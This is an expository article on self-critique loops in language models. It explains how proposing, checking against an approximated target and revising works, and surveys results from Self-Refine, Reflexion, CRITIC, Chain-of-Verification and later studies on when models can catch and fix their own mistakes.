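# Self-critique loops in language models: propose an answer, check it against an approximated target, revise

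## What is a self-critique loop, and what does it check its answers against?

In a self-critique loop, a large language model writes an answer, checks it against a stand-in for the correct answer, and revises it based on the result, often several times. For example, a coding agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Other systems do the same with proofs, summaries and translations. Unlike training, the loop revises the answer without changing the model's weights.

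A self-critique loop has alternatives to consider because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes text generation as repeated sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the book's example, the word after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the", so two runs can differ from the sixth word onward. Twenty runs on one question may produce twenty different answers, some right and some wrong. Each is a candidate, or hypothesis, that the model has proposed and may still change. Some methods choose among candidates without revising them. Best-of-N draws N independent candidates and keeps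 the one that scores highest, while self-consistency draws several and keeps the most common answer.

A model can also judge text, since "does this summary contain a flaw?" is one more question to answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned single models to do every job the loop needs: answer a question about a passage, output Yes or No on whether an answer has flaws, describe a flaw, and write a better answer. In one of their examples the answer places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined answer moves the kingdom into Minecraft. They also turned the verdict into a number,

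$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]},$$

so that a model leaning 51% towards "flawed" and one leaning 99% give different scores, even though both would most likely print Yes.

### Propose, check, revise, stop

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the early work by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides the procedure into an initial response, feedback and refinement. A working loop also needs a rule for when to stop.

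1. Propose. The generator, meaning the model in its role as writer, drafts a candidate $y_0$ for the question $x$.
2. Check. The judge, or verifier, scores the candidate or accepts or rejects it. The judge may be the same model with a different prompt, another model, or an ordinary program. Often it also produces a critique, a written account of what is wrong.
3. Revise. The generator receives the question, the current candidate, the critique and usually the earlier drafts, and samples a new candidate $y_{t+1}$.
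4. Stop, or go back to the check.

The harness is the software that stores the drafts, calls the model again and runs any code. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the revision step as $y_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_t, v_t, h_t)$, where $v_t$ is the judge's report and $h_t$ is the history. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes the policy, which is the model's distribution over outputs. The reward is the score that training pushes the model to raise.

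Stopping rules vary. Jiang and colleagues stop at the first draft with no violations, or after eight revisions. The proof-writing system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) keeps revising until the generator gives its own proof a perfect score or runs out of attempts.

The source of the judge's information also matters. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question and its own output. Self-Refine, the best-known loop built only from prompts, works this way. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as test results, search results, a proof checker's verdict or a person's comment.

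### The true target and the approximated target

The true target, $V^*(x,y)$, is the actual quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, such as whether a proof is valid or a patch fixes the bug. The user cares about this target, but usually nobody can compute it while the model is answering. The loop instead computes an approximated target, $\hat{V}(x,y)$, and revises and stops based on it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between a true utility and a proxy utility. One of its proxies is the average score from 1 to 10 that a model gives when prompted to rate the response.

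Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a loop with right-or-wrong answers by four rates, and two of them belong to the judge. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the judge passes as correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of right ones that it turns down. Revision has a repair rate $\alpha$, the share of wrong answers that one round makes right, and a damage rate $\beta$, the share of right answers that one round makes wrong. If the current candidate is right with probability $b$, another revision changes that probability by

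$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta.$$

Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones. Another round then helps only if $b$, the chance that the current answer is right, is below 0.75. If $b$ is 0.9, another round lowers it to 0.84. Wu and colleagues base their stopping rule on the sign of this expected change and estimate $b$ from the judge's repeated votes, so the judge's errors affect when the loop stops even though they do not appear in the formula. In a loop that stops when the judge accepts an answer, a correct answer is revised only if the judge wrongly rejects it. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) proves this for the translation of mathematics into formal language.

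What can serve as $\hat{V}$? Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and arranged the available signals in a hierarchy of reliability. With rubrics and the model's own opinion given places of their own, the order from the closest approximation to the loosest is roughly this:

1. An exact rule or formal checker. A proof checker accepts no invalid proof, and a program can count words without error. Even so, the guarantee covers only the question as somebody formalised it. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* concedes that a formal statement can pass every available check without this being full evidence that it means what the original meant.
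2. Examples or tests. Running a program on inputs with known outputs gives a reliable verdict on those inputs. A program can pass them all and fail on the next one.
3. A written rubric, which breaks a vague standard into requirements that are easier to judge one by one. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark for revision, scores answers against checklists and in some settings hands the model the items it has missed. The list may leave out something that mattered, and a person or a model still has to decide whether the answer meets each item.
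4. A trained judge, typically a model that has learned from human ratings to predict a score. Its own competence limits it, and a loop can raise its score long after the answers have stopped getting better.
5. The model's own opinion, obtained by a prompt. Chen and colleagues cite an early measurement in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, along with biases towards longer answers and towards the judge's own writing. Self-judgement adds a further problem, which Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call circularity: a gap in the model's knowledge that produced the error also hides it from the critique.
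6. An internal numerical score, such as the probability the model gave its own answer or the degree to which its samples agree. This is the cheapest check of all, and a model can be confident and wrong.

Chen and colleagues present their hierarchy as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. It will have exceptions, since a careless test suite can be worse than a good trained judge. Higher-ranked checks also apply to fewer tasks. For example, a proof checker can't grade a condolence letter, but a model can be used to judge any answer.

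### Why checking might be easier than writing

The loop depends on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, which Kamoi and colleagues trace to the 2022 work of Saunders and colleagues. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. This supports the hypothesis for reasoning, because a judge only has to confirm that each link holds, while a generator has to find the whole chain.

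Sudoku is the plainest case of an answer being easier to check than to find. A person can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Filling the grid can be far harder. In the mathematics magazine Plus, Zoltán Toroczkai estimated that trying every possibility on one hard puzzle would take a leading supercomputer of the day about $3\times10^{19}$ years, although he and Mária Ercsey-Ravasz had a much quicker method. Computer scientists call problems with quickly checkable answers NP and problems with quickly findable answers P. *The P vs NP problem* explains that nobody has shown that any NP problem lies outside P, so the general intuition that checking is easier than finding remains unproved.

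A difference in the difficulty of two tasks does not guarantee a difference in a given model's skill at them. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, and Song and colleagues made it measurable. In its simplest form their method samples many answers, discards those the judge rejects, and compares accuracy before and after:

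$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[V^* \mid \text{judge accepts}] - \mathbb{E}[V^*].$$

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, the judge keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The kept answers are 64% accurate, so the gap between their accuracy and the generator's is 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the judge passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, even if its verdicts sounded confident.

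On 288 small (4×4) Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model in Song and colleagues' test solved 8.8% unaided and gained 17 percentage points when its answers were filtered by its own verdicts. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, because they were poor at solving the puzzles and also too poor at checking them for the theoretical advantage of checking to show up. These models date from 2024, but the finding that the gap between solving and checking depends on the particular model and task still holds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become an accurate verifier while its chance of generating a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that starts near zero can stay near zero.

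Self-critique may not help when a model has to recall a fact it can't look up. If a model without a search engine names the wrong year for a battle, it may have nothing to check the year against. Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at checking such facts than at recalling them, because a model either learned the fact in training or did not. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that figure by less than one percentage point.

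*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates the gap between verifying and producing facts from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a reader can recognise fine prose without being able to write it. It found that models learn to verify a new fact before they can produce it. Asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, yet it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Where the training data held too little about an event, models could neither produce nor verify the facts, and more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall. The 2024 claim of "no gap" was therefore too strong, at least for facts the model has half learned. However, the experimenters supplied the false scores in this test. In a self-critique loop, the model generates a false score from the same memory it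 then uses to judge it, which plausibly makes the error harder to catch.

### A sentence and an email

Suppose a user asks for a sentence containing the words *ladder*, *orange*, *seven*, *train* and *whisper*. The generator proposes "The orange train left at seven." A short program checks for the five words and reports that *ladder* and *whisper* are missing. The first revision is "A whisper came down the ladder as the orange train left." It contains only four of the words, because the generator dropped *seven* when it added the two missing ones. The second revision, "At seven a whisper came down the ladder as the orange train left," contains all five, so the loop stops.

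The check is complete, with $\hat{V}$ equal to $V^*$, if the user wants only the five words, but not if the sentence must also make sense, because a bare list of the words would pass. Even with a complete check, the generator may still fail to produce an answer that passes. Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on tasks like this one, with a program reporting every remaining violation after each draft. On the tasks that required particular words, sometimes in particular places, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases within eight revisions and Qwen3 32B in 40.2%. Averaged over all three kinds of task, the models' success rates ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%.

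Now suppose the request is for an email that will persuade a landlord to replace a boiler. The true target is whether the landlord replaces it, which nobody can know until after the email is sent. A model acting as judge scores the first draft 5 out of 10 and criticizes it for leaving out costs. The first revision adds the repair bills and scores 7. The next critique is that the email lacks a deadline. The second revision adds one and scores 9, and the loop stops. The scores rise much as they did for the sentence, but here they measure one model's opinion of what persuades landlords.

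*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well models judge what persuades people, using a Reddit forum where people post a view and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the people but less likely to persuade the models, so a loop guided by one of these judges might well remove the best part of the email.

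Other results are more favorable to model judges. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge's scores distinguish well between replies that changed a reader's view and other replies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. The favorable and unfavorable results are less contradictory than they look, because a judge can track the average reader and still be poor at predicting what would persuade one particular landlord. A judge can also rank drafts sensibly but set the threshold for "persuasive" too high or too low. That error would hurt a loop that stops at a threshold more than one that keeps the best of several drafts.

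Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that there is no gold standard for measuring persuasiveness. They adapted nine published automated measures and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven different models ranked first on at least one measure, and the average rank correlation among the eight measures reliable enough to compare was 0.25. Some of the disagreement arose because models refused the more manipulative tasks, but the measures still disagreed when refusals were excluded.

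## How does a loop built only from prompts work?

The loop that rewrote the landlord email, with one model as both writer and critic, closely resembles the method in *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which is built from three prompts. Self-Refine is one of a group of prompt loops that appeared between 2022 and 2024. The published results for these loops are out of date because they come from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced. But researchers writing in 2026 reran two of the designs on newer models.

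### Three prompts and a stopping rule

Self-Refine calls the same model, $\mathcal{M}$, at every step. With $\|$ meaning that one piece of text follows another, the method comes down to three lines:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

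The first line produces the draft. Its prompt, $p_{\text{gen}}$, contains a few sample questions with answers, followed by the real question $x$. The second line produces the critique, $fb_t$. The samples in this prompt include critiques, which Madaan and colleagues wrote to be specific (they identify the words at fault) and actionable (they propose a change). In one example, the draft is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The model's critique says the code is slow because it uses brute force and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. The revised program uses the formula.

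The third line rewrites the draft. Its prompt includes every earlier draft and critique, because the prompt is the model's only record of earlier rounds. The critique prompt contains only the question and the latest draft, so the model can't check whether the revision addressed the previous critique.

A stopping function, $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$, ends the loop after a set number of rounds (four in the experiments) or when the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. The loop normally returns its last draft, but this is risky when a revision can improve one quality and spoil another. In one acronym task, four successive candidates scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For acronyms, the loop therefore returned the draft with the highest score. For dialogue, it returned the highest-scoring revision but never the first draft, even if the first draft was better.

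### Large gains on dialogue, almost none on mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they used:

| Task | Measure | First draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Judge's preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a dialogue | Judge's preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Make a program faster | Programs optimized (%) | 27.3 | 36.0 |
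| Make a program readable | Well-named variables (%) | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solve grade-school mathematics | Problems solved (%) | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Invent an acronym | Judge's preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words (%) | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The rows use different scales. The two dialogue figures are win rates, so they add up to 100. A model acting as judge compared the first and final replies and preferred the final one 74.6% of the time. If revision had made no difference, each side would have won about half. The figures measure how often the judge preferred the revised reply, not how much better it was. People who compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 replies broadly agreed, choosing the revised reply 54 times and the original 16 times, with 30 ties.

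In sentiment reversal, according to an automatic classifier, GPT-3.5's unrevised reviews already had the right sentiment in every case when the target was positive and in 92% of cases when it was negative. Self-Refine raised the second figure only to 93.6%, so its gain on this task came mostly from making the reviews more emphatic. Later researchers eliminated the gain on the last task in the table by writing a better first prompt.

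On mathematics, where answers were scored against the known answer, the loop gained 0.2 percentage points. The main problem was the critique. ChatGPT had solved only 74.8% of the problems, but its feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. If both figures describe the same answers, it accepted at least 76% of the wrong ones, even if every answer it criticized was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also tested the loop using the known correct answers to limit revision to the problems the model had got wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, so it repaired only about 13% of its wrong answers. It was poor at fixing errors as well as at finding them. The main mathematics runs may also have had this help, since an appendix describes using the correct label to decide when the loop moved on.

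### What the critique and the extra rounds add

Madaan and colleagues tested how much the critique mattered by replacing it with a generic one, such as an instruction to improve the code's efficiency, or by leaving it out and having the model rewrite its draft.

| Task and model | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
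| Sentiment reversal (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific critiques worked best on all three tasks, but how much they helped varied a great deal. On the programming task, ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9. Rewriting them without a critique added 0.9 points, and using specific critiques added another 2.7. Sentiment reversal failed entirely without a critique.

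Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from programming and mathematics in which the loop had not improved the draft, and most of these failures came from a bad critique. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model mishandle a good critique. However, in a third of the successful cases they read, the revision worked even though the critique was partly wrong.

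Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over three models, the score for making programs faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. The score for writing sentences that include required words rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then to 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal gained about a point per round, from 33.9 to 36.8.

The method also needed a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, could write first drafts but often failed to produce critiques in the required format. Even when given a correct critique, it tended to repeat its answer or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT did the critiquing and rewriting, Vicuna's mathematics score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT alone scored 74.8%, so there was little reason to start from Vicuna's draft.

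### Other ways to check a draft

The other well-known prompt loops of the period differ from Self-Refine mainly in where the check gets its information. (Another option is to train a separate judge, which takes more than prompts.)

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic published a few months before Self-Refine, has a model check its replies against written principles. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harm and drew one at random for each round. The model first had to identify how its last reply was harmful and then rewrite it. In the paper's example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and rewrites the reply as a warning against doing it. The model revised every reply four times, with no verdict that could end the loop early, and the researchers used the results as training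 data.

A scoring model trained on human preferences rated each successive revision less harmful but also less helpful. Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a less harmful reply worked about as well, which seems to conflict with Self-Refine's result on sentiment reversal. A plausible explanation is that the rewriting prompt in Constitutional AI already describes the fault to remove, so the critique adds little.

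When an attempt at a task fails, a model using Reflexion writes a note about what went wrong, and the harness restarts the task with the last few notes in the prompt. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues tested this in a text simulation of a household. Told to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the agent picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed. It then wrote a note to find the lamp first, and succeeded on the second attempt. The loop completed 130 of 134 tasks, using a simple rule that detected failure when the agent was repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions.

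For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the harness ran them. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on a similar set called MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. The loop stopped as soon as the model's tests passed, but 1.4% of the programs that passed on HumanEval were wrong, and 16.3% on MBPP. On 50 hard Rust problems, they also removed one part of the method at a time. The full loop solved 68%, against 60% for a single attempt. Tests without notes brought no improvement, and notes without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the model couldn't detect when its program was already correct and kept editing it. Tayal and colleagues also warn in their 2026 survey that when notes persist, a bad one can spread its mistake to later attempts.

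*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools, such as a search engine. For a factual question, the model writes a search query, reads a short extract from the top result, uses it to criticize its answer, and revises the answer, up to three times. On 500 questions from AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions, this raised ChatGPT's exact matches with an accepted answer from 51.8% to 62.0%. With the same prompts but no search engine, ChatGPT had to make up the evidence itself, and the score reached only 55.2%. For an older model, text-davinci-003, revising without the search engine gave a lower score than keeping the first answers.

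Tools helped less on grade-school mathematics, where ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with a tool that ran the model's code and to 77.0% without it. Tayal and colleagues also note that a model can receive an accurate error message and still blame the wrong part of its program.

In Chain-of-Verification, a model checks the facts in its draft without seeing the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) reports that a model tends to repeat a false statement already in its prompt. The method therefore turns the draft into separate factual questions, answers them in a fresh prompt, and then corrects the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

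On 56 questions of this type, 17% of the names in Llama 65B's first lists were correct. The figure rose to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the check questions, and to 36% when it could not. Most of the gain came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The model still answers the check questions from its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) considers this a particular problem in fields such as engineering, where answers depend on detailed and changing information.

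ProCo (progressive correction) checks an answer by working backwards from it. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, have the model hide one condition of the problem and use its answer to try to recover that condition. Suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the question is how many they have together. If the model answers 41, it must then find X given that Keith has X books, Jason has 21, and together they have 41. The result is 20, which matches the original problem, so the loop accepts the answer. An answer of 42 would give 21 and fail the check, and the model would try again with a warning that the answer is probably not 42.

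On grade-school mathematics with GPT-3.5, ProCo turned wrong answers into right ones 8.2% of the time and right answers into wrong ones 2.5% of the time. Simply asking the model to review its answer and find mistakes gave rates of 7.6% and 9.1%, so ProCo's advantage came mostly from spoiling fewer correct answers. ProCo suits short problems whose answer is a number or a name. It can miss an error when the model misreads the problem the same way while solving it and while working backwards from the answer, because the model can then still recover the hidden condition from a wrong answer.

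### Correcting against a description of the task

A 2026 method called Self-Thought drops the critique altogether. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, argue that critiques tend to patch the surface of an answer when the model has misunderstood the task. Their loop first distils the task into a template, $d_t$, and then writes a new answer with the template in view:

$$d_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{abstract}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{solve}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, d_t)$$

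The template lists the problem's variables and constraints and restates the problem in a more general form. For the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, it might specify that the solution must use each number exactly once. The approximated target is now the model's description of what any answer must satisfy, instead of its evaluation of one answer.

Wan and colleagues compared Self-Thought with Self-Refine and Reflexion on five tasks: the Game of 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They ran Reflexion without external feedback, so it lacked the test results that had helped the original with programming. These are the average accuracies, in percent, after one round of correction:

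| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 23 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 34 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 55 | 72 |

Self-Refine lowered the average for three of the four models. On the Game of 24, for example, GPT-4o-mini got 39% of the problems right at first. The published figures imply that Self-Refine then repaired 18% of the wrong answers and damaged 63% of the right ones. Self-Thought repaired 83% of the wrong answers and damaged 5% of the right ones.

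The gains were much smaller for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so o3-mini's rise from 80.0% to 86.7% on the 2024 set means two more correct answers. All four models are now old. Wan and colleagues began their experiments before GPT-5 was released and did not repeat them with it.

Some of the improvement might come from planning before answering rather than from correction. Wan and colleagues tested a version that used the template prompt to produce the final answer directly, and it did worse on both AIME sets. A version that summarized the problem in ordinary prose also did worse, although it used a similar number of steps. Both results suggest that writing out the structure of the task as a separate step helps.

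A model can also use templates from another model. Llama-3.3-70B rose from an average of 28% to 44% with its own templates and to 62% with templates from GPT-4o-mini. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 11% to 22% with its own templates and to 28% with GPT-4o-mini's. However, Wan and colleagues chose the shared templates from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected itself. Identifying those cases requires the right answers, so a user facing a new kind of problem would first need some solved examples.

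## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

Self-Refine made GPT-4o-mini worse at the Game of 24 because it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed incorrect ones. To fix a mistake, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, locate the error and correct it. When a loop fails, comparing accuracy before and after revision doesn't show whether the model missed the error, picked the wrong step, or found the error but wrote a bad replacement.

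### Revision with and without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, write feedback on its answer, and then answer again with the feedback in the prompt. The model could revise its answer up to twice. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

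In the first version of the test, Huang and colleagues followed earlier studies and used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. This loop can't spoil a right answer, because it never revises one. On multiple-choice questions, it can also succeed by elimination. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that a very simple program can solve a question with $n$ options after at most $n-1$ rejections, just by never repeating an answer.

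Huang and colleagues then took away the answer key, so the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. Accuracy (in percent) fell in every row below:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
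| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much too large to be chance, since that test used all 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this set often seem relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

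The wording of the request matters too. One prompt told the model to review its previous answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at $5 for four, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it replied that it had made a mistake. More neutral prompts reduced the harm but didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0% when it was asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. When it was asked to report any serious problems, its accuracy fell to 88.0% after one round.

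Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's successes, writing a sentence or paragraph that uses 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all the words, but the critique prompt had it identify the missing ones, so the revision step had better instructions than the first attempt. With the original prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after revision. When they told the model at the start to include all the words, it covered 81.8% without any revision. Applying Self-Refine's revision prompts to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven calls to the model instead of one.

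Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into standards for judging other experiments. They call a test unrealistic if the loop uses information that a real user wouldn't have, such as the correct answer. They call it unfair if the first attempt could easily have been better, for example because its prompt left out a requirement. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first attempt contained sample answers with the wrong labels, while its revision prompts had suitable instructions. By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to 2024 in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where answers are unusually easy to check, such as lists that a model can verify item by item.

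The survey also found that models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback. Their main weakness was that they struggled to write such feedback themselves.

### When the judge rejects right answers

Rejecting right answers can do as much damage to a loop as accepting wrong ones.

Stechly and colleagues measured both errors for GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, including the Game of 24, with 100 problems of each kind. In graph coloring, the model had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. In Blocksworld, it had to plan moves to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld was the same puzzle with the names of objects and actions disguised. GPT-4 wrote an answer, judged it in a separate call, and tried again with all the earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's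 judgment with an ordinary program that judged every answer correctly and reported the first error it found.

| Puzzle | Single answer: solved (%) | GPT-4 as judge: solved (%) | Program as judge: solved (%) | GPT-4's false rejection rate (%) | GPT-4's false acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
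| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 97.1 | 0.5 |

In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected almost every correct solution, so it usually kept revising after finding one until it ran out of rounds. Its final answer was then a later, usually worse, attempt. Its false acceptance rate was low only because it rejected nearly everything. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had its lowest false rejection rate. The drop in the Game of 24 amounts to only two problems and may be due to chance.

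The result for the Game of 24 is still surprising, because the check is simple arithmetic and Kamoi and colleagues list the game among the tasks suited to self-correction. When GPT-4 was shown expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labeled only 79.1% of them correct. Most of its false rejections therefore came from bad arithmetic, but it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and rejected the answer anyway. In graph coloring, its critiques cited connections that did not exist.

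Stechly and colleagues also varied how much feedback the program gave GPT-4. In three of the four puzzles, reporting only that an answer was wrong worked about as well as describing the first error: 36% against 38% in the Game of 24, 38% against 37% in graph coloring, and 10% against 8% in Mystery Blocksworld. Asking the original question up to 15 times, without critiques or any memory of earlier attempts, kept most of the benefit as long as the program picked out the right answers. The team concluded that the accuracy of the verdict mattered more than the content of the critique. Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, because describing the first error gave 87%, compared with 60% for a bare verdict and 68% for fresh attempts.

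### Newer models, and tasks that are easy to check

The models in these experiments date from 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with five newer models, on tasks where they thought revision was more likely to help. Each model revised its answer once, without an answer key or outside tools.

One task was Boolean satisfiability. The model receives a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true", and must set every variable to true or false so that each clause holds. As with Sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. The other main tests were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent:

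| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
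| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last row combines two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, so Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the exam questions.

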